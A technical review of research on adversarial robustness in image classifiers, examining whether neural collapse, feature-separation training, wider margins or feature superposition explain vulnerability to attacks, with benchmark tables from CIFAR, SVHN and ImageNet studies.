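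Separating the classes inside a network is not enough to protect it from attacks. Networks trained for long enough separate their training classes almost perfectly, yet attacks can still fool them on every image. Some studies that add separation to adversarial training report higher robust accuracy, by up to about three points, but their experiments don't show that the separation caused the gain.

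### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network labels every training image correctly, its features settle into a simple pattern. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, define it for the layer before the output. Let μ_c be the average feature vector of class c and μ_G the average over all C classes. Four things happen as training goes on:

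- The features of every image in class c shrink towards μ_c.
- The centred means μ_c − μ_G become equally long, and the angle between any two of them becomes the same, with cosine −1/(C − 1).
- The output weights of each class come to point in the same direction as its centred mean.
- The network's label becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

The cosine follows from the centring. Let u_1, …, u_C be the centred means, scaled to length 1, and let s be the cosine between any two of them. The centred means sum to zero, so

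0 = ‖u_1 + … + u_C‖² = C + C(C − 1)s

and s = −1/(C − 1). For ten classes this is −1/9, or about −0.11, which is an angle of 96.4 degrees. No other arrangement of ten directions has a lower average cosine, because the squared length of their sum can't be negative. Two classes point in opposite directions, while 100 classes are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.01.

After neural collapse, the classes barely overlap, because each has shrunk almost to a point and the points are as far apart in angle as they can all be. If the ten centred class means have length 1, any two are about 1.49 apart, and the border between them is about 0.75 from each. Su and colleagues note that earlier researchers expected neural collapse to help against attacks.

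### Attacks on collapsed networks

Su and colleagues trained two convolutional networks (VGG and ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They trained for 400 passes through the data, enough for neural collapse to appear. Attacking the training images with ten steps of projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 then cut accuracy to 0%. Random noise of a similar size barely disturbed the collapse.

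When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by true class, the features no longer had any clear structure, but much of it came back when they used the network's wrong labels instead. The average feature vector for each wrong label pointed in nearly the same direction as the ordinary mean of that class, although its length could differ. They call this "cluster leaping".

In a second experiment, the researchers chose the wrong labels themselves, pushing every image of class 1 towards class 2, class 2 towards class 3, and so on. Every attack succeeded. The averages of the attacked classes were again almost evenly spaced in angle, but their lengths were unequal and the images were more spread out around them.

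In the first experiment, the attack moved the features close to the direction of another class's mean, although it was designed only to increase the loss for the correct class and could have left them somewhere between the classes. A defence that only checks whether an image's features point towards some class mean would therefore let many attacked images through. Checking the features' length as well might catch some of these images.

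Neural collapse occurs on training images, but Su and colleagues confirm that it does not hold on test images, so overlap could still explain failures on new photographs. Collapse in the last layer also doesn't rule out overlap in earlier layers, for example through superposition. But the attacked training images had well-separated features in the layer that decides the label, and the network still misclassified all of them.

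### Why separated features can be easy to reach

The distance between two classes in feature space shows how far the features must move to change the label. An attacker changes the input, so it also matters how much the features move in response. If a collapsed image's features are 0.75 from the decision boundary and move by at most L for each unit of change in the input, the image is at least 0.75/L from the boundary in input space. Training on unmodified images can set the feature distance to 0.75 without limiting L.

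Two networks can even have identical features on all the data and differ greatly in robustness. In the earlier example, class A's inputs lie between −2 and −1 and class B's between 1 and 2. Suppose each network computes a single feature h(x) and answers A when h(x) is negative.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Feature on all of A's inputs | −1 | −1 |
| Feature on all of B's inputs | +1 | +1 |
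| Where the feature rises from −1 to +1 | between −0.98 and −0.92 | between −1 and 1 |
| Decision boundary | −0.95 | 0 |
| Shift needed to reach the boundary from −1 | 0.05 | 1 |

Both networks show perfect neural collapse because each class has a single feature value and the two centred means point in opposite directions. Measuring the features on ordinary inputs could not distinguish the networks, yet one is twenty times easier to attack at −1.

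Su and colleagues also tested how attacks affect each layer, using a simple classifier that picks the class with the nearest average feature vector. In the early layers of the standard networks, this classifier still gave the correct label to about 40% of the attacked images, including test images. In later layers it nearly always failed. This may be because the attack's effect starts small and grows from layer to layer. The attacks targeted the whole network, so the 40% is not a robust accuracy. An attacker who targeted the early-layer classifier directly would probably fool it more often.

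### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training separates the classes at attacked inputs too. In the example above, an attacker with a radius of 0.9 can move an input from −1 to −0.1. The first network labels −0.1 as B, so adversarial training would penalise that network, while the second network still labels it A.

Su and colleagues trained networks this way until the networks labelled all the training images correctly, with and without an attack. Neural collapse appeared again, this time in the attacked images too. The class means of the attacked and ordinary images matched, but the attacked images were more spread out around them. A classifier that chose the nearest class mean was also robust to these attacks.

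Networks trained with TRADES show that robustness does not require collapse. TRADES penalises any difference between the network's output for an image and its output for an attacked copy. Su and colleagues found that these networks also fitted the training data and resisted attacks, but their features were roughly ten times further from collapse by the same measures and never reached the even spacing. The penalty compares each image only with its own attacked copy, which may be why images of the same class could keep different features.

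On test images, robust training left the features even further from collapse than standard training did. This fits the fact that such networks handle training images much better than new ones. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training labelled only 47.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack.

### Removing the overlap with the nearest other class

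Singh and colleagues try to reduce feature overlap during adversarial training. For each batch of 128 images, their method works as follows:

1. Attack each image with projected gradient descent.
2. Compute the network's output z for the attacked image, and find the most similar output z* among images of other classes in the batch.
3. Subtract a small correction from z, which is meant to remove the part that z shares with z*.
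4. Apply the same kind of correction to the output for the unmodified image.
5. Update the network using the loss on both corrected outputs.

The paper often describes z as a feature vector, but its theoretical section treats it as the logits. The corrected output is

z̃ = z − λ (⟨z, z*⟩ / ‖z‖²) z

where ⟨z, z*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and λ, which sets the strength of the correction, is 0.001.

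This formula subtracts a multiple of z, which makes all the logits slightly smaller in the same proportion. Removing the projection onto z* would require subtracting a multiple of z* instead. Suppose z = (3, 1) and z* = (1, 3), so the logit gap is 2. Fully removing the projection of z onto z* would give (2.4, −0.8) and widen the gap to 3.2. The printed formula with λ = 1 gives (1.2, 0.4) and narrows the gap to 0.8. With λ = 0.001, the gap changes from 2 to 1.9988. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the square in the denominator, which changes the amount of shrinking but not the direction.

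Singh and colleagues prove that the correction lowers a bound on how quickly the logits can change, and argue that this improves robustness. But rescaling all the logits together doesn't move the boundary, so the correction could only help indirectly, by changing what the network learns.

They compared the method with several kinds of adversarial training on ResNet-18 networks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Their main baseline was MART, which puts extra weight on images the network already gets wrong. Squeeze training penalises differences between the most and least harmful changes near an image, and DWL-SAT gives more weight to images close to the boundary. The table gives accuracy in per cent. PGD-20 is projected gradient descent with 20 steps.

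| Training method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.78 | 51.30 | 47.63 | 24.60 | 45.96 |
| TRADES | 82.41 | 52.76 | 49.37 | 24.71 | 49.51 |
| MART | 80.70 | 54.02 | 47.49 | 25.13 | 44.98 |
| Squeeze training | 83.10 | 54.62 | 50.50 | 25.61 | 50.54 |
| DWL-SAT | 80.60 | 52.10 | 47.90 | 23.90 | 46.10 |
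| Projection removal | 81.26 | 54.82 | 49.14 | 26.31 | 48.35 |

Under AutoAttack, projection removal beat MART by 1.65 points on CIFAR-10, 1.18 on CIFAR-100 and 3.37 on SVHN. It had the best result on CIFAR-100, but TRADES and squeeze training did better on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, its lead over MART on CIFAR-10 shrank to 0.23 points. Singh and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier publications, so differences in training could explain part of the gains.

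They do not report testing the defence against an attack adapted to it. This matters less than it would for many defences, because the correction applies only during training and AutoAttack can directly test the ordinary network that results.

The gains don't follow the pattern expected if reduced overlap caused them. Singh and colleagues say that SVHN's classes overlap less in feature space, which should leave less room for improvement, but the gain over MART was largest there. Varying λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 by only 0.7 points, and every setting scored above MART. The comparison omits the most useful setting, λ = 0, which switches off the correction and leaves everything else the same.

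The feature measurements are also hard to interpret. For attacked CIFAR-100 images from ten classes, the silhouette score rose from −0.008 to 0.009. This score compares an image's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class, on a scale from −1 to 1, so both values indicate heavy overlap. The ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them rose from 0.13 to 0.46. But a more robust network will tend to keep attacked images closer to their own class, whatever made it robust. Showing that separation came first would require measuring it on unattacked images.

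Singh and colleagues motivate their method by showing that digits in an adversarially trained MNIST network have nearest neighbours from other classes. But according to the text, they searched only among images of other classes, so no other result was possible. They also reduced the features to two dimensions before searching, which can make separate classes appear to overlap.

### Earlier attempts to separate features

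RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, lists several older methods that shape a network's features. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) has a robust accuracy of 0.28% on CIFAR-10, and *ClusTR* (2020), which clusters the features by class, has 0.00%. Both networks label about 90% of unmodified images correctly.

*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used metric learning, which trains a network to give inputs of the same class similar features and inputs of different classes dissimilar ones. Its network reached 47.41% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for an earlier adversarially trained network of the same design. But *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reached 53.42% on a wider network by stopping ordinary adversarial training before robust accuracy began to fall. The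 three-point gain over the older baseline could therefore come from the training schedule.

### Training for a wider margin

Training can try to increase the margin, the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary, instead of separating the features. This targets robustness more directly because it accounts for the network's sensitivity to input changes. If a training step slightly raises the correct class's logit gap at the nearest boundary point, the boundary there moves away by about that increase divided by the norm of the gap's gradient with respect to the input. The nearest boundary point may then be somewhere else, so training has to find it again and repeat the step.

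*MMA Training* (2020) uses adversarial training to maximise this input-space margin. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists the resulting network's robust accuracy as 41.44%, below the 44.04% of the earlier adversarially trained network. The earlier network is larger, so the comparison doesn't show whether maximising the margin helped or hurt robustness.

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) scored much higher, at 63.89%, with a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 10 million extra synthetic images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), whose title and leaderboard entry don't emphasize boundaries, reached 67.31% with the same network design and 20 million synthetic images. The two methods differ in data and training, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much the margin matters. The first network was more accurate on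 unmodified images, at 93.69% against 92.44%.

Two methods in Singh and colleagues' table also use margins. MART, which includes a margin penalty for misclassified images, beat ordinary adversarial training by 2.7 points under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, but the advantage disappeared under AutoAttack. DWL-SAT estimates each image's distance to the boundary and gives the closest images more weight in a loss similar to that of TRADES. On SVHN, it beat TRADES by 2.8 points under PGD-20 but was 3.4 points worse under AutoAttack.

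AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two follow the gradients of different losses, one looks for the smallest successful change, and one makes random changes without using gradients. If a method does well only against PGD-20, gradient masking may explain its score.

Once the boundary is further from an image than the attack radius, widening the margin cannot improve robust accuracy on that image, and it may take space from other classes. *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (2021) aims to reduce excessive margins. With a small ResNet and a million synthetic images, it reached 57.09% robust accuracy and 86.86% ordinary accuracy. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reached 56.66% and 83.53% with the same network design and number of synthetic images.

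### Boundary thickness

Boundary thickness measures how gradually the network's probabilities change from one class to another. It is computed along straight lines, each running from an image x of class i to an attacked copy x′ that the network assigns to class j. The thickness along a line is the length of the part where the difference between the two probabilities, p_i − p_j, lies between two chosen values, such as 0 and 0.75. The network's thickness is the average over many such lines.

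With two classes, a probability difference of 0 means a logit gap of 0, and a difference of 0.75 means a gap of about 1.95. If the gap changes along a line at a steady rate of 10 per unit of distance, the band between these two values is about 0.19 thick. At a rate of 1, it is about 1.95 thick. An image whose probability difference is above 0.75 must cross the whole band to reach the boundary along that line, so the band's thickness is a minimum distance in that direction. The boundary may be closer in other directions.

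Thickness also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of them by ten makes the boundary ten times thinner without moving it. Dividing them by ten could make it thicker, but it would also make the network less confident, so an image might start inside the band. A training method could therefore change the measured thickness without making attacks harder.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has no entry presented as a boundary-thickness defence, so it can't be used to compare such defences with other methods. A fair test would compare networks with the same design, data and training length, and measure the distance to the boundary as well as its thickness.

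### How to tell whether separation caused a gain

The first test of projection removal would be to train several networks with λ = 0 and several with λ = 0.001, keeping everything else the same. If the second group is more robust, the correction matters, but it could be helping only by rescaling the logits. Replacing z* with the output for a randomly chosen image, or shrinking all the logits by a fixed 0.06%, would show whether the nearest other class contributes to the improvement.

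One would then need to check what changed inside the network. The distance to the boundary depends on the logit gap divided by its gradient norm, so a network can become more robust by widening the gap or by responding less to changes in the input. Separation explains the added robustness if this ratio has grown mainly because the gap widened. Both quantities must first be corrected for the overall scale of the logits, for example by dividing them by the average length of the logit vector. If the gap is then the same but the gradient is smaller, the network has become less sensitive.

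Testing robustness also requires an attack suited to the defence. MeanSparse (2024) modifies an adversarially trained network by adding a step that removes small deviations of each feature from its average. This can cause gradient masking, so RobustBench also reports results from an adapted attack that calculates gradients using a smooth approximation of the step. The CIFAR-100 figures come from a separate RobustBench list.

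| Network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse appeared to improve all three networks by one to two points. Under the adapted attack, all three networks with MeanSparse scored lower than the originals had under AutoAttack. Gains as small as those reported for feature separation can disappear in the same way when a defence changes the network at test time.

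### Where the highest robust accuracy comes from

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) with a very large WideResNet and 300 million synthetic training images. The network labels 93.68% of unmodified images correctly. Bunzel names a MeanSparse network as the most robust in *VanillaBench* (2026), at 75.28%, but that figure doesn't include the adapted attack. Bunzel found no RobustBench entries newer than 2024.

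Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. They predict from these trends that the robustness of current methods would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power.

Extra data has also helped small networks far more than feature separation has so far. A ResNet-18 variant trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 58.50% on RobustBench. In Singh and colleagues' table, the ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 47.63%, and projection removal had 49.14%. The training methods differ in other ways too, but the gap is large.

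The highest reported robust accuracy on ImageNet appears to be 71.0%, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by adversarially training a vision transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. The previous best in their comparison was 59.6%, from a network called Swin-L. The top RobustBench entry for ImageNet in Bunzel's survey is a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, with 62.12%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for Swin-L without MeanSparse, but on a random sample of only 1,000 images, where the sampling error is about 1.5 points.

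Wang and colleagues kept the computation manageable by training first on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on larger images with stronger attacks. They also varied the network and the data separately.

| Vision transformer | Training data added to ImageNet | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | none | 74.8% | 54.7% |
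| Huge | none | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million images | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | 13 million images, longer training | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | 13 million images, longer training | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large | 400 million images, longer training | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | about 1.3 billion images, longer training | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Moving from the large to the huge network raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points without extra data, and by 2.2 points with 13 million extra images and longer training. More varied data also raised the large network's robust accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%, even though the network processed the same total number of training samples.

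Robust networks still tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robust networks on RobustBench with standard networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

The ImageNet record did involve a form of feature separation. On the web images, Wang and colleagues trained the network to match each attacked image with its own caption rather than the captions of other images. This pulls the image's features towards those of its caption and away from those of the others, but it is applied to attacked images, unlike the separation that arises in standard training. Their scaling experiments vary the network, the data and the length of training, but not this loss, so they don't show how much it contributed.

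## Can features that share directions inside a network cause vulnerability?

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is one possible reason small changes in the input can have large effects. The features' directions overlap, so many small changes to different features can add up. Experiments on small artificial networks show that superposition can create adversarial examples. The evidence from image classifiers is much weaker. In one experiment, removing most of the overlap between class directions in the last layer barely helped against attacks.

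### Three features in two dimensions

In research on superposition, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that a network represents as a direction in its activation space. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activations with that direction. If two directions are at right angles, moving the activations along one doesn't change the reading of the other, but a plane has room for only two such directions.

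Suppose a network has to fit three features into a plane and gives them unit vectors at 120° to one another:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), w_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. Moving 1 unit along w_1 therefore raises the first reading by 1 and lowers each of the other two by 0.5. This unwanted effect on the other readings is called interference.

Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns them into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the first two are too low. This error adds little to the training loss if the two features rarely occur together.

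An attacker can create combinations of features that rarely occur in the data. Suppose a target feature has an overlap (dot product) of 0.3 with each of 100 other features. Raising one of them by 0.01 shifts the target's reading by only 0.003, which the network can suppress by subtracting a small constant. Raising all 100 by 0.01 shifts it by 100 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3. If each feature has its own input coordinate, this change has an ℓ2 length of 0.1. A change of the same length to the target's own coordinate would shift its reading by only 0.1.

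The possible amplification depends on how many features share each dimension. Raising feature j by 1 changes the reading of feature t by w_j · w_t, so the largest shift in that reading per unit of ℓ2 length is

√(Σ_j (w_j · w_t)²)

If n unit vectors are spread evenly over m dimensions, this equals √(n/m), which is about 1.22 for the three features in the plane and about 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

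### Overlapping directions without overlapping classes

Features can share directions even when whole classes are far apart. Neural collapse, for example, puts three classes at 120° to one another, yet their directions interfere.

Interference changes a label only if it affects the competing classes unequally. Suppose a network stores the evidence for three classes as x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + x_3w_3, where the w_i are unit vectors 120° apart, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network uses the dot product of this sum with each w_i as the logit for class i. The logit gap between the first two classes is then 1.5(x_1 − x_2), which doesn't depend on x_3. The same holds for the other pairs, so the network always picks the correct label.

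With four classes in a plane, the interference no longer cancels. Suppose their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The logits are then x_1 − x_3, x_2 − x_4, x_3 − x_1 and x_4 − x_2. The input (1, 0.9, 0, 0) belongs to class 1, which has a logit of 1, followed by class 2 with 0.9. An attacker changes the input to (0.97, 0.93, 0.03, −0.03), a change of ℓ2 length 0.06. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the logits for classes 1 and 2 are now 0.94 and 0.96, so the network predicts class 2. The attack worked partly by changing the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which had much lower logits.

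In general, a linear network can fit k classes into k − 1 dimensions without mislabeling any inputs, but with fewer dimensions it must mislabel some. Its region for one class then includes inputs that belong to another. If those inputs are rare in the data, ordinary accuracy can still be nearly perfect.

### Varying superposition in toy networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes the small network that most later experiments copy, and reports that the network became more vulnerable to attack as the number of features per dimension rose. According to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. The original researchers hesitated to say how much this explains adversarial examples in practice.

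Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and argue that superposition may be the primary cause. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to rebuild them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Learned directions have a length of about 1, so the sum of the squared weights divided by 20 is roughly the number of features per dimension. Any value above 1 indicates superposition.

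Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through feature density, the probability that a feature is present in an input. They trained 30 networks with densities from 1.0 down to 0.1, and sparser data produced more superposition. They then attacked each network with changes a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack from the 2022 experiments. Under their own gradient attack, vulnerability dipped where the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Each feature in such a pair interferes with only one other, so vulnerability seems to depend on how the features are arranged as well as on how many there are.

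Changing the density also changes the data used to test the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller, because sparser inputs leave fewer active units for an attack to exploit. They also ran the experiment in reverse, making the networks more robust through adversarial training and then measuring superposition. At a given density, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, the standard network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

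The reverse experiment doesn't show that reduced superposition made the networks robust. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reproduces the result over a narrower range of densities and proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop features that are easy to attack, which leaves fewer to store. To test this, Elimadi gave 30 features a strength of 6 and the other 70 a strength of 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four densities, including two at which standard networks kept all 100.

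The experiment's design made this outcome likely. The attacks had a length of about 1, which was a tenth of the average input's length and five times the largest value a weak feature could take. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature, even in a network that stored every feature separately. Adversarial training may reduce superposition simply because storing weak features no longer helps the network.

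All these networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them. The experiments measure vulnerability as the rise in reconstruction error under attack, so they don't test whether an attack crosses a decision boundary.

### Superposition in a toy classifier

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built a toy classifier in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They divided each input's values into k groups, one per class, and defined the correct label as the class whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the values into m dimensions and computes k logits from the compressed values. Because the correct label can be recomputed after any change to the input, the researchers counted a changed input as adversarial only if the network's label changed and the correct one did not.

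For an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget, they prove that the best change δ for raising the logit of class b relative to class a is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, w_a and w_b are the directions from which the network reads the two classes, and ∝ means "proportional to". Each input changes in proportion to the overlap between its own direction and w_b − w_a. The attack therefore also changes the inputs of unrelated classes whose directions overlap with that difference, as in the four-class example.

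Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this prediction. Their cosine similarity with the predicted direction was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of about 0.

The match between the attacks and the formula is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. The formula is the gradient of the logit gap, and a gradient attack on a linear network will approximately follow that gradient with or without superposition. In an independent 2026 replication, attacks also matched the formula when the network had a separate dimension for each class, although those attacks did not produce adversarial examples.

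Experiments that change the amount of superposition are better evidence. The table shows robust accuracy at a radius of 0.2.

| Size of the network's internal space | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

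More classes could make the task harder even without superposition, but that can't explain the whole pattern, because robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% with eight classes in two. In the replication, which used a stronger attack and longer training, the figures were 70.5% and 18.7%. The exact figures depend on the attack and the training, but the difference is large in both studies.

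In another test, Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes. The network learned class directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. They also kept one class's direction at right angles to the others, which remained in superposition. Attacks between two of the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

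These results show that superposition can be enough to cause adversarial examples. However, in this task superposition is hard to separate from an inability to compute the right answer. A linear network with too few dimensions must be wrong on some inputs, and an attack finds them. A deep image classifier might have enough capacity to avoid such errors and still learn a function that is easy to attack.

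### Vulnerability without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues also found that superposition isn't necessary for vulnerability. They trained a network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. The network represented the numbers using sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and the directions for these features were at right angles to each other.

The network gave the correct output for every ordinary input, but attacks could still make it produce wrong ones. Each number enters the network as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the attacks made small changes throughout one of these lists. The successful changes were waves at the frequencies the network used, so they altered the sines and cosines it computed.

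The researchers could then construct such attacks without gradients. For the sum 0 + 0, a constructed attack needed an ℓ2 length of 0.22, close to the 0.17 that projected gradient descent needed. Changing a single entry required a length of 0.97, and changing all entries equally required 6.20. None of the attacks transferred to networks that used other frequencies.

The attacked lists don't represent whole numbers, so nothing like them appeared in training. Even so, the result rules out the claim that all adversarial examples require superposition.

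### Transfer through shared features

Two networks can be vulnerable to the same attacks if their decision boundaries are similar, as Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST. Shared features could explain why the boundaries are similar. If a second network has the same feature directions as the first but rotated by a matrix Q, the attack formula gives

(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_b − Qw_a) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_b − w_a) = W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

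because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The best attack is therefore the same for both networks, even though their activations look different.

The angles between feature directions matter as well as the number of dimensions. In an example from Stevinson and colleagues, two networks each represent three classes in a plane. The first two classes have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both networks. The third points along (1, 1) in one network and (1, −1) in the other. An attack that turns the first class into the second doesn't change the third class's inputs in the network with (1, 1), but changes them strongly in the network with (1, −1).

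To test whether similar arrangements lead to transfer, researchers trained networks with seven classes in two dimensions on data with different correlations. In some data the features were independent, in some they occurred in pairs, and in some they followed a cycle in which neighbouring classes tended to occur together.

| Training data | Similarity of feature arrangements | Attacks that transferred |
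|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0.23 | 18% |
| Paired features | 0.47 | 32% |
| Cyclic pattern | 0.88 | 94% |

The researchers propose that training reduces interference between features that often occur together. Stronger correlations leave fewer good ways to arrange the features, so separate training runs are more likely to find the same arrangement. Features in real photographs are also strongly correlated, so networks trained on them might converge in a similar way.

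Attacks transferred more often between networks trained on correlated data, and differences in vulnerability don't explain this. With four classes in two dimensions at a radius of 0.05, 98% of attacks transferred between networks trained on fully correlated data, compared with 21% for independent data, even though robust accuracy was about 95% in both cases.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

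Nobody has a complete list of the features in an image classifier, so Stevinson and colleagues controlled only the directions of the classes. They inserted a bottleneck of m dimensions just before the output, which forced CIFAR-10's ten classes to share those dimensions. In the first version, they added the bottleneck to a vision transformer they had already trained. Tighter bottlenecks increased transfer and lowered the ratio of robust accuracy to ordinary accuracy.

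In a later version, they trained the whole network together and tested more datasets and network designs. The table shows results for their vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Corrupted images have ordinary problems such as blur, noise or bad weather. The last column gives the correlation between the attack's pattern in the input and its pattern in the bottleneck, across the classes other than the original label and the new one.

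| Bottleneck dimensions | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with the bottleneck pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The correlation also rose as the bottleneck tightened in a ResNet-50 (from 0.33 to 0.80) and an MLP-Mixer (from 0.15 to 0.70). When classes have to share few dimensions, their arrangement therefore helps predict what an attack looks like.

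In the network with a bottleneck, overlap between the class directions is a poor predictor of how often attacks succeed. Accuracy on corrupted images rose with the size of the bottleneck while accuracy under attack stayed low, and Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. But the same figures also count against overlap as the main cause. In the toy task, going from four classes per dimension to one raised robust accuracy from 11.1% to 98.7%. In the network with a bottleneck, going from five classes per dimension to one raised it only from 11.5% to 13.8%. As a share of ordinary accuracy, it fell from 20% to 15%, the opposite of the trend in the first version.

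Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten removed most of the overlap between class directions. In the ResNet-50, the average overlap fell from 0.60 to 0.12. Ten evenly spread directions would overlap about as much, and their interference would cancel out of the differences between logits, as it does with three classes at 120°. The attacks may still exploit superposition in earlier layers, which the bottleneck doesn't control.

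The explanation of transfer also has limits in image classifiers. In the networks trained only on CIFAR-10, similar classes such as cats and dogs were close together in every run, probably because they were hard to distinguish. When the researchers started from a network pretrained on 14 million images, accuracy was near 100% and the class directions were roughly evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. A shared arrangement of classes in the last layer is therefore unlikely to explain any transfer of attacks between such networks.

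### Estimating superposition in ordinary networks

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to estimate the features of networks without a bottleneck. This second network learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition.

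A robust network may also discard fine detail, which could make its activations easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlap. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested alternative explanations like this one. It is unclear which network the results describe, because Gorton and Lewis call it a ResNet-18 but list layer widths that belong to the larger ResNet-50.

They also found that attacked images activate more features. In the last group of layers, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under projected gradient descent, as one would expect if the attack exploits many overlapping features at once. But the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also need more features to rebuild any unusual activation.

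Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and got mixed results. They calculate each dictionary feature's share p_i of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives an estimate of superposition.

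Adversarial training sometimes increases superposition. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, the training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the effective number of features by up to twofold on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. They conclude that networks with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while networks short of capacity have to drop some.

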